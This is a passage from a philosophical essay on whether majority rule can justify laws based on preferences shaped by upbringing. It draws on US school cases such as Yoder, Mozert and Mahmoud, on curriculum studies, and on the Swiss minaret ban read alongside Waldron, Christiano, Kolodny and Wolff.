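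Taking her vote away would be much worse than disagreeing with her reasons. Officials could not reliably identify the 40 adapters, because they would have to know what people would think under a law those people had never lived under. Even if officials could identify them, the remaining 60 votes would split evenly, so one person's change of mind would settle the law for all 100. Under law A, officials would be removing supporters of A, so anyone who wanted B would have a strong interest in finding as many adapters as possible.

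Gentler filters have a similar fault. Elster considers requiring citizens to take part in discussion before they vote, so that their preferences are better informed. He objects that the people who meet a demanding requirement come disproportionately from the privileged part of the population. In Narsapur, the lace makers would have been among the first to drop out because they already had to run a household and make lace. Their husbands could have attended an evening meeting more easily, so a rule meant to correct for women's lack of options would have left the men to vote on their behalf.

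## Compulsory schooling and the reply that some moral paternalism is unavoidable

A majority can leave an adult's preferences alone, but somebody will teach a five-year-old what to want and what to think wrong. A majority that makes school compulsory does some of this teaching. Defenders of majorities therefore reply to the argument from upbringing that some moral paternalism is unavoidable, so a law isn't unjustified merely because it imposes values that people never chose.

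People who give this reply may mean any of three claims:

- Someone must form children's values, so there is no untouched preference for a law to respect.
- Enforcing any moral rule, even the rule against murder, overrides somebody.
- Deciding whose preferences count is itself a moral judgement, so nobody can avoid making one.

All three claims are true, but it is less clear that they justify any particular law. Three American disputes are a good test, because in each a public authority wanted to teach children something their parents didn't want them to learn.

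### Two more years of school for the Amish

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three Amish fathers who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The children were Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each.

The Amish accepted eight years of school because they thought children needed to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it rewards competition and worldly success, and because it takes teenagers away from home at the age when they should be learning Amish work and preparing for adult baptism. Pennsylvania already had a compromise in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The fathers' lawyer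 proposed the same arrangement before the trial, but Wisconsin's superintendent of schools refused.

The Court ruled for the fathers. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the church would be ill-equipped for any other life, but Chief Justice Warren Burger found no evidence for this. He wrote that nobody could assume the majority was right and the Amish wrong. He also saw that the state could not be neutral, because two more years of high school would "in large measure influence, if not determine" a child's religious future. Leaving school two years earlier would also influence that future, and Burger left the choice to the parents.

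He insisted that the fathers won only because their objection was religious. If they had rejected modern values for personal and philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the constitution's protection of religion would not have covered them. Thoreau had worked out his opinions largely for himself, while the Amish had inherited theirs from almost three centuries of ancestors. The Court therefore came close to reversing the control version of the argument, on which an opinion carries no weight if its holder could not control how it formed.

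Justice William Douglas dissented in part because his colleagues had weighed only the parents' interests against the state's. Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs were against high school, so he voted for her father. But nobody had asked Barbara or Vernon, and he wanted new hearings to find out what they thought. He wrote that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the fathers, not the children, and that there was no sign the children disagreed with their fathers. This is a reasonable answer about a criminal trial, but it left the children, whom the decision would affect most, without a say.

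Frieda testified that religion was her only reason for leaving school, but she had learned that religion in the home of the man whose conviction was at issue. If Vernon had asked to stay in school, he might likewise have picked up the idea during eight years in public classrooms. The philosopher Kenneth Henly, whom *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* (1997) quotes, observed that whether a kind of life would please a child often depends on how adults have raised him. Adults therefore can't decide how to raise him by asking whether that life would please him. This is the problem of adaptive preferences, arising before the child has the preferences.

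Asking the children would still have been worthwhile. A boy who wants to stay in school despite an Amish upbringing gives better evidence of what suits him than one who repeats what he has heard at home. Upbringing also doesn't determine what everyone chooses. Douglas cited reports that 30 per cent of members had left one Amish church in Pennsylvania, and that up to half had left in other places.

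The fathers' preferences came from an Amish childhood, although baptism in late adolescence had given them a chance to accept or refuse that life. The legislators who wanted two more years of school had mostly grown up in the wider society. The children's preferences were only partly formed, and the court's decision determined who would continue to shape them.

### Parents who objected to exposure

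In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a reading series that their children's public schools required. The parents said the books contained witchcraft, treated values as relative, and implied that any kind of faith in the supernatural was acceptable. They also feared that the books would lead their children to feminism, humanism and pacifism. The trial judge let the children skip these lessons and learn reading at home while attending school for everything else. A federal appeals court reversed him, reasoning that the pupils only had to read and discuss the books and did not have to profess a belief or do anything their religion forbade.

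Stolzenberg (1993), in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, argues that courts have misunderstood this complaint by treating a parent's interest in passing on beliefs as if it were an adult's interest in keeping her own. A Baptist woman can read about Hinduism and remain a Baptist, but her seven-year-old has few settled beliefs, and what he reads will affect which ones he acquires. Judges tend to say that exposure to other views leaves a child free to choose her own way of life. The parents objected to that freedom because they didn't want their children to think of faith as something people choose.

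The article's title comes from a poem quoted by Danny Boggs, an appeals judge who joined the decision reluctantly. In the poem, one person draws a circle that shuts another out, and the person shut out draws a larger circle that includes them both. Boggs thought the board would have drawn the larger circle by letting the children skip the lessons, since its refusal had driven them from the school. Stolzenberg points out that the board could have quoted the same poem, because in its view a single reading programme included all the children, and exemptions would have shut some of them out of the wider society.

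The parents wanted their children to share their beliefs, and the board wanted the children to be familiar with many beliefs. Neither had chosen the upbringing that led them to want this. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* draws on the work of the legal scholar James Dwyer, who distinguishes actions that mainly concern a person's own life from efforts to control somebody else's. A woman who refuses to read a book for religious reasons is making a choice mainly about her own life, but if she stops her daughter from reading it, she is trying to control her daughter's. The parents and the board were both trying to direct a child's life, so neither could claim, as the 40 villagers who fish on Sundays can, that they only wanted to be left alone.

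### Storybooks in Montgomery County

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the parents in a similar dispute. The mostly elected Board of Education in Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters in the 2022–23 school year, including five for pupils aged roughly 5 to 11. In one, a prince who can't find a suitable bride falls in love with a knight, and the whole kingdom celebrates their wedding.

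At first the board told parents when teachers would use the books and allowed children to leave the room. In March 2023 it announced that it would end both practices. Officials said that the number of opt-out requests was disrupting classes, and that pupils who saw classmates walk out might feel stigma and isolation. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition to restore the notices and opt-outs, and a group of Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued.

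The Court voted six to three to order the board to notify these parents and let their children leave while the lawsuit continued. Justice Samuel Alito described the books as "unmistakably normative" because they presented some values as worth celebrating and others as wrong. The board had also given teachers suggested answers. If a pupil said that a character born a girl couldn't be a boy, the teacher might reply that the comment was hurtful. Alito thought this went beyond exposure. He added that the label didn't matter, because the test under *Yoder* is whether the lessons substantially interfere with a child's religious development. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that public schools give children of every background practice in living together, and can't do this if parents may withdraw children from any idea that conflicts with their religion.

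One pupil had asked the board to let students like her leave lessons that went against her religious beliefs. According to a news article that the Court cites, a board member felt "kind of sorry" for her and wondered how far she was "parroting dogma" learned from her parents. The board member was using the argument from upbringing against someone in the minority. She may have been right about where the girl got her views, but that didn't show that they were mistaken or insincere. The board's student member, who had spoken on the other side at an earlier meeting, must also have learned those views somewhere.

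Verfassungsblog's *Silencing Children's Rights* (2025) criticises the ruling for expanding parents' rights without concern for children's rights. The criticism seems fair, since the order lets parents remove a child from the lesson whether or not the child wants to leave. But the order didn't remove the books, so the board could still teach its values to every child whose parents accepted them.

### What lessons do to opinions

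Alito assumed that young children are likely to accept a teacher's moral message without question. But the legal scholar Tyll van Geel, whose work Stolzenberg discusses, collected evidence that schooling has little effect on political beliefs. People with more education do tend to be more attached to democratic values, but van Geel suggested that they may have been different to begin with. Stolzenberg thought this was plausible but speculative.

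Economists have since found a way to separate the two explanations. When a government changes school lessons in different regions at different times, researchers can compare pupils who just missed the change with slightly younger ones who experienced it. They then subtract the difference between the same age groups in regions where the lessons stayed the same.

Davide Cantoni and colleagues used this method in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, province by province. Official documents described the attitudes the books were meant to encourage, so the economists could compare these aims with the results. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, were more likely to consider China democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets.

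The typical shift was around a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 up about eight places. The books didn't produce the attitudes the government wanted on the environment or ethnic minorities, and the evidence on behaviour was mixed. Students at a leading university are unusually good at learning from a textbook what they are supposed to say, so the effect on other pupils may have been different.

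Benjamin Arold, Ludger Woessmann and Larissa Zierow studied a change in the other direction in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (2022). Between 1972 and 2004, West German states ended compulsory religious education at different times and let pupils take ethics instead. People who went to school after the change were slightly less religious as adults, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average. They also prayed less, went to church less often and had more equal views of men's and women's roles, and fewer of them married. The economists found no effect on ethical and political values more generally, which is not what one would expect if, as Devlin thought, shared morality depends on shared religious teaching.

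The two studies show that governments can influence what people believe, though less than they might hope or parents might fear. Neither study shows how five storybooks affect a six-year-old. The books are a much smaller part of school than years of politics or religion lessons, but younger children may be easier to influence.

The German results also show that a state still influences people when it gives them a choice. The law affected how many adults later went to church, whether it made religion lessons compulsory or optional.

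### No untouched preferences

The claim that someone must form children's values is therefore right, and it gives Mill a good reason to exempt children from his principle of liberty. Porat's *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law* extends the claim to adults. He argues that legal rights, public spending and the structure of society shape people's preferences from birth, and that no state can prevent this. He asks why governments shouldn't then shape preferences deliberately when this would do more good than harm, and do so openly, so that the public and the courts can scrutinise what they do.

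A footnote in the same article mentions an obvious answer, that unavoidable side effects don't justify intentional changes. This answer deserved fuller discussion. A council that builds a road will change how people like to spend their weekends, but that doesn't entitle it to campaign against fishing. Porat also discusses the danger that officials will change people's preferences to suit themselves, gradually adopting harsher or less visible methods. The Chinese textbooks illustrate this danger, because the government that wrote them benefited when students trusted its officials.

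The claim refutes the view that the law should follow what people would have preferred if nobody had influenced them, because no such preferences exist. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make all influences equally good, just as having to feed a child something doesn't make all foods equally good.

The claim is also much weaker when a law applies to adults. The village that votes to forbid Sunday fishing can easily avoid fining parents who fish, even though it can't avoid influencing their children, who will learn one thing if they see boats on the lake every Sunday and another if they never do.

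### Murder, and what counts as paternalism

The claim that every moral rule overrides somebody depends on examples such as murder. To assess these examples, we need to distinguish paternalism, which interferes with someone without her consent for her own good, from other grounds for a law. Moral paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin discusses in *Moral Paternalism* (2005), aims to make her morally better rather than healthier or richer. Whether a law is paternalistic therefore depends on the reason for it, and the village could forbid Sunday fishing for several reasons.

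| Reason for the ban | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| The lake is running out of fish. | Protecting others |
| Fishermen keep drowning in the Sunday crowds of boats. | Paternalism |
| Fishing on Sunday makes a man selfish, and he would be a better person if he stopped. | Moral paternalism |
| Fishing on Sunday is wrong, even if it harms nobody and changes nobody's character. | Legal moralism |

A law against murder overrides the murderer's preferences, but it isn't paternalism of any kind, because its purpose is to keep other people alive. It would be just as good a law if it did nothing for his character. It does show that a law can be justified despite overriding somebody's preferences, but the argument from upbringing is consistent with that. That argument is only against laws whose sole justification is the majority's opinion, and the law against murder is justified by what happens to the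 victim.

A defender of the majority may answer that people also learned from their parents to care about victims, which is no doubt true. But people from very different homes agree that killing is wrong, and even a murderer usually objects when someone tries to kill him. This agreement makes it less likely that one peculiar upbringing explains the belief, though it doesn't prove that the belief is true. The belief that fishing becomes wrong on Sundays depends far more on the home a person came from.

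School laws can be paternalistic towards one person but not another. Wisconsin fined Jonas Yoder for the sake of his daughter Frieda and of other citizens, who would have to live with her and might have to support her, rather than for his own good. The state's treatment of Frieda was partly paternalistic, but so was her father's. Some paternalism towards her was unavoidable, because a 15-year-old always has someone making decisions for her, and it is less objectionable than paternalism towards him would be.

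The board in Montgomery County also gave a reason that wasn't paternalistic, which was that pupils might feel isolated when their classmates left the room. The U.S. Supreme Court examined this reason and concluded that the board couldn't consistently treat this exemption as intolerable while letting children leave lessons on sexuality and other activities. It's reasonable to doubt that the situations were alike, since a child with two fathers may feel worse when classmates leave during a story about a family like hers. But this is at least a dispute about what happens to particular children. The Court would have had nothing to examine if the board had said only that somebody must form children's values.

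Moral paternalism towards adults exists. A village that jailed its fishermen to make them more devout would be practising it, but the village could choose not to jail them. Moral paternalism is therefore unavoidable only towards children.

### Cafeterias and cigarettes

Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the best-known argument from unavoidable influence in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). They imagined a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food comes first. She has to put something first, so any order she chooses will affect what people eat. Sunstein and Thaler thought she should choose the order that made customers better off. They also cited a company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Participation rose from 49 to 86 per cent.

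They called this "libertarian" because customers could still take the cake and employees could still leave the plan. Only the starting arrangement is unavoidable. A director who locks the cake away can't defend that by saying that some food had to come first. Similarly, a school must use some books in its lessons, and its choice will influence pupils. But Montgomery County's decision to stop letting children leave those lessons was separate and needed its own justification.

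The comparison is imperfect because a customer chooses her own lunch, while a parent decides whether a child leaves the lesson, so the right to leave protects the parents' choice more than the child's. That may be a reason to worry about such exemptions, but it doesn't make refusing them unavoidable.

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, proposes banning cigarettes and trans fats and making restaurants serve smaller portions. Any decent person would stop a man who was about to drink antifreeze because he thought it was a sports drink, and she thinks many ordinary choices are similar mistakes. Education and high prices have not been enough to end smoking, since about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she was writing. We already accept seat belt laws and prescription requirements for some drugs. She can't find a clear line between these laws and the ones she proposes, so she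 thinks we should permit paternalism whenever it does people more good than harm, counting the psychological and social costs of interfering.

Accepting some paternalism doesn't mean accepting whatever the majority votes for, because Conly's test applies to each law separately and some laws will fail. Her case also relies on the goals that people already have. Most smokers, she says, wish they had never started, so a ban would help them do what they want. But the 40 villagers don't wish they fished less on Sundays. Conly's argument therefore gives little support to a majority that wants to change people's goals.

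She also denies that human irrationality entitles one group to rule another, because everyone reasons badly. She therefore wants a democratic government to make the paternalistic laws. But voters reason badly too, so her evidence is a reason to be cautious about the judgment of majorities as well as that of smokers.

Even if some influence is unavoidable, a majority has to compare its law with the alternatives to justify it. Wisconsin's alternative was the Pennsylvania plan, with three hours of school a week. The state may have had good reasons to think this was too little education, but it needed to give them. It couldn't rely on the fact that Amish children would learn their values from somebody.

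### An education for choice

Some philosophers try to settle these disputes by asking what the child will need later. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults hold in trust for them. A girl of six can't yet choose a religion or an occupation, but adults can already violate her right to choose later by raising her to be fit for only one kind of life. Justice Byron White had a similar concern in *Yoder*. He voted for the fathers but thought the question was close. He agreed that a state may try to give children an option other than the life they have led, and he said he would have seen a ban on all schooling very differently, which would narrow a child's options much more than the loss of two years.

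Feinberg saw that it is odd to speak of a person choosing her own life when her upbringing produced the self that chooses. He answered that children contribute to their own upbringing from early on. A baby already has a temperament, her parents respond to it, and her own wishes influence her upbringing more as she grows. Frieda Yoder's parents had formed her values, but unlike someone in whom a hypnotist plants a belief, she had probably played some part, by 15, in becoming someone who didn't want to go to high school.

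Amy Gutmann argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that neither parents nor the state own children. She held that even a parent who knows his way of life is best has no right to impose it on his daughter if this deprives her of the ability to choose a good life. Gutmann gave democratic majorities considerable power over schools, but held that they may not exclude any child or use schools to suppress rational discussion of different ways of life. Harry Brighouse made a slightly weaker demand in *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), that schools teach children how to examine their way of life without pressing them to do it.

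Parents like those in *Mozert* can object that this education instils values too. Teaching children to compare religions also teaches them that religion is something to compare, which their parents don't believe. The Amish don't admire self-distinction, and a school that prepares every pupil to design her own life teaches her to admire it. It is also impossible to keep every option open. Studying physics takes time away from learning to farm, and a girl who grows up among six faiths will never know what it is like to have grown up inside one. In *Yoder*, an expert on Amish society testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community in the United States. If he was right, the schooling meant to keep Frieda's options open would eventually have made Amish life unavailable to everyone, including her.

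The objection is correct, and people who favour an education for choice would do better to admit it and defend the values they are teaching. One defence is that these values leave people more room to change their minds. A girl who has finished high school can still ask for baptism and live on a farm, whereas someone who leaves the church at 25 with eight years of schooling will find it hard to become a doctor. This is a real difference, but one of degree, because a person who has learned to question everything may find it just as hard to return to a faith that discourages questions.

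A better defence is that children become voters. Someone who has heard only one view of Sunday, or of marriage, will struggle to judge whether her opinion would convince people who grew up differently. As an adult, she will help make laws that those people must obey. The 40 villagers therefore have a strong interest in how the 60 were educated. Teaching children about other ways of life is partly for their own good, but it also protects the people they may later outvote. This argument is weaker against the Amish, who mostly keep to themselves, than against parents whose children will take a full part in politics.

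### Why the majority doesn't win by default

The reply that some moral paternalism is unavoidable is most effective against the control version, which requires people to have controlled how their opinions formed. If other people must form every child's values, nobody could meet that requirement.

The reply does little against the debunking version. Somebody had to teach the 60 villagers something about Sunday, but that doesn't make what they learned more likely to be true. Chinese students had to get their ideas about officials from somewhere too, but the government would have wanted them to trust officials whether or not officials deserved it. If anything, the reply makes checking more important, because it implies that everyone reaches adulthood with opinions that other people have influenced.

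The reply only partly succeeds against the independence version. It shows that an opinion isn't flawed just because other people helped form it, but it doesn't justify methods that bypass reasoning. Parents and schools can teach a child in ways that leave her able to revise what she learned, or in ways meant to prevent her from ever doing so.

The claim that deciding whose preferences count is a moral judgement doesn't help the majority much either. The U.S. Supreme Court made such a judgement when it counted the Amish fathers' religious beliefs and said it would not have counted Thoreau's philosophical ones. Saying that every preference should count equally is also a moral judgement, and so is saying that unchosen preferences shouldn't count. Since nobody can avoid these judgements, neither side can be faulted for making one. But a judgement can still be well or badly supported, and it isn't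 better supported because more people share it.

The three claims also don't establish who should decide. "Someone must form children's values" is true whether that person is a parent, a priest, a teacher or a king. Judges gave the decision to parents in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* and left it with a school board in *Mozert*, and in all three cases someone went on forming the children's values. Suppose the Amish became the majority in a county and voted to close every high school. They could defend their law on the ground that someone has to form children's values, with as much justification as Wisconsin had for its compulsory schooling law. Because the argument supports both laws equally well, it can't establish which majority, if either, was entitled to pass its law.

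There are better reasons to give the majority some part in education. Taxpayers pay for public schools, children grow up to be everyone's fellow citizens, and some parents neglect or mistreat their children. Parents also have claims, since they usually know their child best and care about her most. As she gets older, her own wishes should count for more. These considerations favour dividing authority over education, which also prevents any one group from controlling everything children hear, as the ruling party tried to do in East Germany.

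Unlike children, adults who disagree about a law already have values and don't need anyone to finish raising them. A majority that wants to overrule them has to explain why it should decide, and its most promising explanation is that voting is a fair way to settle disagreements.

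## The Swiss ban on minarets and the defence of majority rule as a fair procedure

Switzerland is a hard test for that explanation, because its citizens can change their constitution by direct vote. Campaigners who collect 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on an amendment, which passes if it wins a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's regions. On 29 November 2009, 57.5 per cent of voters approved adding the sentence "The building of minarets is prohibited" to the constitution. Turnout was 53 per cent. The ban lost only in the cantons of Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt.

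Switzerland had four minarets at the time, and nobody used them for the call to prayer. Hirter and Vatter (2009), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 29. November 2009*, put the number of Muslims at about 400,000, or roughly one resident in twenty. Most had come from the former Yugoslavia or Turkey, and more than 80 per cent were foreign citizens, who could not vote. The ban won by about 400,000 votes, so if every Muslim in the country, including children, had voted against it, the result would have been close to a tie.

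The campaign grew out of local protests after a few Muslim communities applied for building permits. One of them wanted a six-metre minaret on the roof of a Turkish cultural centre. Politicians from the right-wing Swiss People's Party and a small Christian party then launched the initiative. Their poster showed missile-shaped minarets on a Swiss flag beside a veiled woman. The government, parliament, the churches, the trade unions and the main business federation all recommended a no vote.

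### What the voters said

Interviewers telephoned 1,008 eligible voters in the two weeks after the referendum and asked those who had voted for their reasons. Among supporters of the ban, 35 per cent said minarets were a symbol of Islamisation, and 29 per cent said Muslims didn't need them because mosques were enough. Another 19 per cent said minarets would spoil the Swiss landscape, and 16 per cent wanted to defend Christianity, often because some Muslim countries forbid church towers. Only 15 per cent complained that Muslims in Switzerland didn't obey the law.

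Hirter and Vatter warn against reading the result as a general rejection of Muslims. They found that 64 per cent of voters thought the Swiss and Islamic ways of life were compatible, and even among those fully convinced of this, 49 per cent voted for the ban. However, the share of respondents who said they had voted yes was nine percentage points below the actual result. Some supporters evidently kept quiet about their vote or didn't take part in the survey, and their reasons may have been harder to admit.

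A voter who dislikes the look of minarets is at least objecting to something she would see. Banning them in reprisal for what other countries do is much harder to defend, since a Bosnian family in Zurich has no say in whether Saudi Arabia allows churches. Support for the ban also varied widely with background. It won 76 per cent of voters whose highest qualification was an apprenticeship and 34 per cent of university graduates, and it ranged from 40 per cent in Geneva to 71 per cent in the small rural canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden. These figures don't prove that schooling or place caused anyone's opinion, but a Muslim in Geneva could reasonably suspect that he had lost partly because of where other people grew up.

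### The courts, and a second ban

Opponents of the ban first petitioned the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which refused to hear them because Swiss law allows no appeal against such a popular vote (Open Society Justice Initiative, *Ouardiri v. Switzerland*). Several Muslim organisations and Hafid Ouardiri, a former spokesman for the Geneva mosque, then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2011 the court declared the complaints inadmissible. It held that none of the applicants was a victim of the ban, because none had claimed to be planning a minaret.

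ECHR Blog's *Swiss Minaret Decisions* (2011) compares this with the court's 1981 decision on Northern Ireland's law against homosexual acts. That applicant had not been convicted either, but the court accepted that the law forced him to change how he lived. The court thought Ouardiri remained free to practise his religion, so it must have assumed that minarets are not part of practising Islam. The blog also raises the hypothetical case of a Swiss law that made it impossible for Muslims to marry other Swiss people, and the question of whether a Muslim would have to announce an engagement before he could complain. According to Eurasia Review's *Strasbourg Turns Down Appeal Against Swiss Minaret Ban*, the court did say that Swiss judges could examine whether a future refusal of a building permit complied with the European Convention on Human Rights. But it did not decide whether the ban itself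 violated anyone's rights.

In March 2021, 51.2 per cent of voters approved a second initiative from the same campaigners, to ban covering the face in public. The Federal Office of Justice's *Federal Council opposes ban on full facial coverings* (2021) explains that the government opposed it partly because very few people in Switzerland wore full facial coverings. The law took effect in January 2025, with fines of up to 1,000 francs. International IDEA's *Ban on face coverings in public spaces enters into force* (2025) notes exceptions for places of worship, health and art, but none for religious dress in the street. A Muslim organisation called the decision a signal of exclusion.

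### A fair vote between people who disagree

Step 2 of the argument from upbringing assumes that the majority's opinion has to justify the law. The best defence of majority rule rejects this assumption. It concedes that an opinion doesn't gain moral weight by being popular. Marmor (2003), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, remarks that "few things become good or desirable only because most people want them." On this defence, people's opinions determine which law they get, but enforcing it is justified because those who disagreed settled the matter by a fair procedure, one that treated them as equals.

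Marmor gives the example of a book club whose members want to read different books. By voting, they show respect for one another. One member may love Russian novels only because her grandmother did, but this doesn't make the vote less fair. He also imagines a father who books a skiing holiday without asking his teenage daughter. Even if she will enjoy it and it is the best choice for her, she has a legitimate complaint, because a good result isn't all that matters to the person affected.

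But club members can skip a book they don't like without being fined. A defender of majority rule needs to explain why an equal say matters enough to justify coercion. Philosophers have given several answers, which differ in what they require of voters.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people who disagree about justice often still need a common policy. He argues that majority voting doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion for the sake of agreement, and that it gives each person's opinion as much weight as possible without giving it more than anyone else's. A coin toss would also treat people equally, but it would give no weight to their opinions. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, majority rule is the only procedure that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one switched vote break a tie.

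Waldron's argument requires voters to act in good faith, voting for what they believe is right for everyone. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he adds that most of them must take individual and minority rights seriously, even if they disagree about what those rights are. They don't need to have chosen the upbringing behind their views. A Swiss woman who thought carefully about religious freedom and concluded that minarets were a claim to political power would meet these conditions, even if she was mistaken. It is less clear that the Swiss majority as a whole met them. In the survey, 37 per cent of the ban's supporters agreed that its sponsors were simply making propaganda against foreigners. Waldron is also mainly defending legislatures, whose members have to listen to one another, and the Swiss parliament had voted 132 to 51 to recommend rejecting the ban.

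In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases part of his case for democracy on how opinions form. He argues that people's judgements about justice tend to favour their own interests and the way of life they know, usually without their noticing. If one group ruled alone, its laws would probably reflect its biases, and everyone else would have reason to suspect that their interests counted for less. People can see that an equal vote treats them as equals, even when they think the result unjust. Christiano thus accepts much of the argument from upbringing's account of opinion but draws the opposite conclusion. Since circumstances have shaped everyone's judgement, nobody's should have special authority. His argument requires that voters do not use their power to deny, in a way everyone can see, that others are their equals.

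Niko Kolodny asks even less of voters' opinions. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he argues that the value of democracy lies in how citizens stand towards one another. A servant is inferior to even a kind and sensible master, as a subject is to a wise king. When everyone has the same opportunity to influence a decision, a person who loses can't point to anyone who ranks above her. This holds even if the voters are selfish or badly informed. Kolodny does want the influence to be informed and the voter's own, so he would object if a hypnotist controlled the ballots.

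Kolodny's account has an awkward result for Switzerland, since most of the people who might have wanted minarets had no vote. Swiss citizens stood above them in just the way he objects to. One answer is that every state reserves national votes for its citizens and that foreigners can apply for citizenship. This answer is reasonable for someone who arrived last year, but weaker for someone who came from Kosovo as a child and has paid Swiss taxes for 20 years. Marmor doubts that legal citizens should count differently, morally, from other residents.

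Someone may also ask why votes should be equal if some people judge better than others. Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, and with enough of them, Swiss graduates could have defeated the ban. But graduates no more chose their upbringing than apprentices did, and longer schooling is not a good enough reason to give one person more say than his neighbour over a law both must obey. Marmor sees a difficulty here, because respect for autonomy matters most when choosing for oneself is more important than choosing correctly. This is the case when people choose a holiday, but may not be when they vote on a law about other people's religion.

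The 40 fishermen in the village can't object that people learned to believe in an equal say, because their own complaint relies on the same belief that nobody has a natural right to rule anybody else.

### Minorities that keep losing

People accept an equal vote more easily when they sometimes win. A villager who loses the vote on Sunday fishing may be in the majority next month, when the village decides where to build a bridge. Swissinfo's *Voters used minaret ban to halt spread of Islam* describes a study in which the political scientist Adrian Vatter examined 300 national and cantonal votes since 1960. Proposals to improve the position of foreigners and religious minorities did worst, especially when the public thought a group was badly integrated and held different morals. Proposals to help language minorities or disabled people often passed.

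French-speaking Switzerland also lost the minaret vote, but French speakers are a majority in several cantons and can govern many of their own affairs there. Muslims are not a majority in any canton. The requirement that a majority of cantons approve an amendment protects groups that live close together, so it did not help Muslims, who are scattered across the country.

Christiano treats permanent minorities as a limit on democratic authority. Members of a group that almost always loses can vote, but other people largely shape the society they share. He distinguishes this from oppression, because the majority might treat the group quite well and still never have to consider its views. The group's complaint is harder to explain on Kolodny's account, since each member has the same opportunity to influence the result as anyone else. Kolodny could call the outcomes unjust, but the inequality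 that mainly concerns him would be absent.

Waldron warns against assuming that everyone who loses a vote is a victim. A vote about a minority's rights involves two minorities, the people whose rights are in question and the people who lose the vote, and these can be different people. In Switzerland more than a million people voted against the ban, and most of them can't have been Muslims. This is an encouraging sign about the voters, but it doesn't give a Muslim who is a foreign citizen any more power.

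A group can't earn special protection just by losing often. A party that believes the earth is flat will lose every election because it persuades nobody. A group has a stronger complaint when it keeps losing on matters that mainly concern its own members, and when the majority can win without listening to it. Possible remedies include proportional representation, self-government in some matters, and a veto over certain laws. If Muslims had a veto over rules about mosques, it would be hard to decide who speaks for them, since many may not want a minaret.

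### What a majority may not take away

In 1959 an all-male Swiss electorate rejected votes for women in national elections by about two thirds. Male voters reversed that decision in 1971, but in 1990 those in Appenzell Innerrhoden still refused women the vote on cantonal matters, until the Federal Supreme Court forced the canton to allow it. These votes all followed majority rule, but they couldn't be fair because they excluded half of the adults whose equal standing was supposed to make majority rule fair.

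If a majority may coerce people because majority rule is fair between equals, it may not use that permission to abolish their equality. This limit protects the right to vote, and probably the freedom to speak, publish and organise, without which a minority could not become a majority. Christiano extends the protection to basic personal liberties, arguing that a majority that denies some people freedom of conscience publicly treats them as inferiors, even if it counts the votes fairly.

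It is debatable whether the minaret ban crosses this line. Its defenders can say that Muslims kept about 160 mosques, cultural centres and prayer rooms, and that almost none of these had a minaret. Losing a tower is much less serious than losing a vote or a place to pray. But the ban applies to only one religion's towers and still allows church steeples. A limit on the height of all new religious buildings would have addressed the complaint about the landscape, and ordinary planning rules already covered much of it. This unequal treatment is the best reason to think the majority went beyond what a fair procedure permits, even if the practical loss was small.

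People also disagree about which rights to protect, and someone has to settle that too. Waldron points out that judges who disagree about rights decide by voting among themselves. ECHR Blog notes that the European judges decided the minaret ban cases by a majority, apparently because the seven of them could not all agree. Letting seven judges decide instead of millions of voters may still be sensible, since judges have to hear both sides and give reasons, and a majority of voters is poorly placed to judge a complaint against itself. But the judges also have their own upbringings, and the public never voted for them.

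### Whether losing a vote means being ruled by others

A more radical objection is that an outvoted person is ruled by others even when the vote is fair and his rights are safe. Robert Paul Wolff made this objection in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He held that people have a duty to be autonomous, meaning that they should decide for themselves what to do and never obey a command merely because someone issued it. A state claims authority, the right to have people obey for that reason. Wolff concluded that autonomy and authority are incompatible. A direct democracy that required unanimity would be an exception, because everyone would live only under laws they had approved.

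Majority rule doesn't meet this standard, since the 40 villagers must obey a law they voted against. Wolff considered the reply that citizens have promised to accept the result. He agreed that such a promise could bind them, but thought they would give up their autonomy by making it, much as a man would by promising to obey a king.

However, requiring unanimity has a serious drawback, because it leaves everything as it is until everyone agrees to change it. This would have helped Muslims in 2009, since one no vote would have stopped the ban. But it would also have let a single slaveholder block abolition, and it would have left reunited Germany without a pension system for as long as one easterner or westerner objected. When one person can block 99 others, those 99 are still ruled by somebody else.

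Wolff's objection is also to authority, and a defender of majority rule may claim only legitimacy, which would let the village fine a fisherman without giving him a duty to stay at home. This answers Wolff's argument as he stated it. But the fisherman still pays the fine, and he may not care much whether the village has authority or only legitimacy. Kolodny's answer addresses his situation more directly, because it explains why losing to equals is better than obeying a superior. The fisherman still doesn't control the law, but nobody else in a village of 100 people does either.

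### Preferences about how other people live

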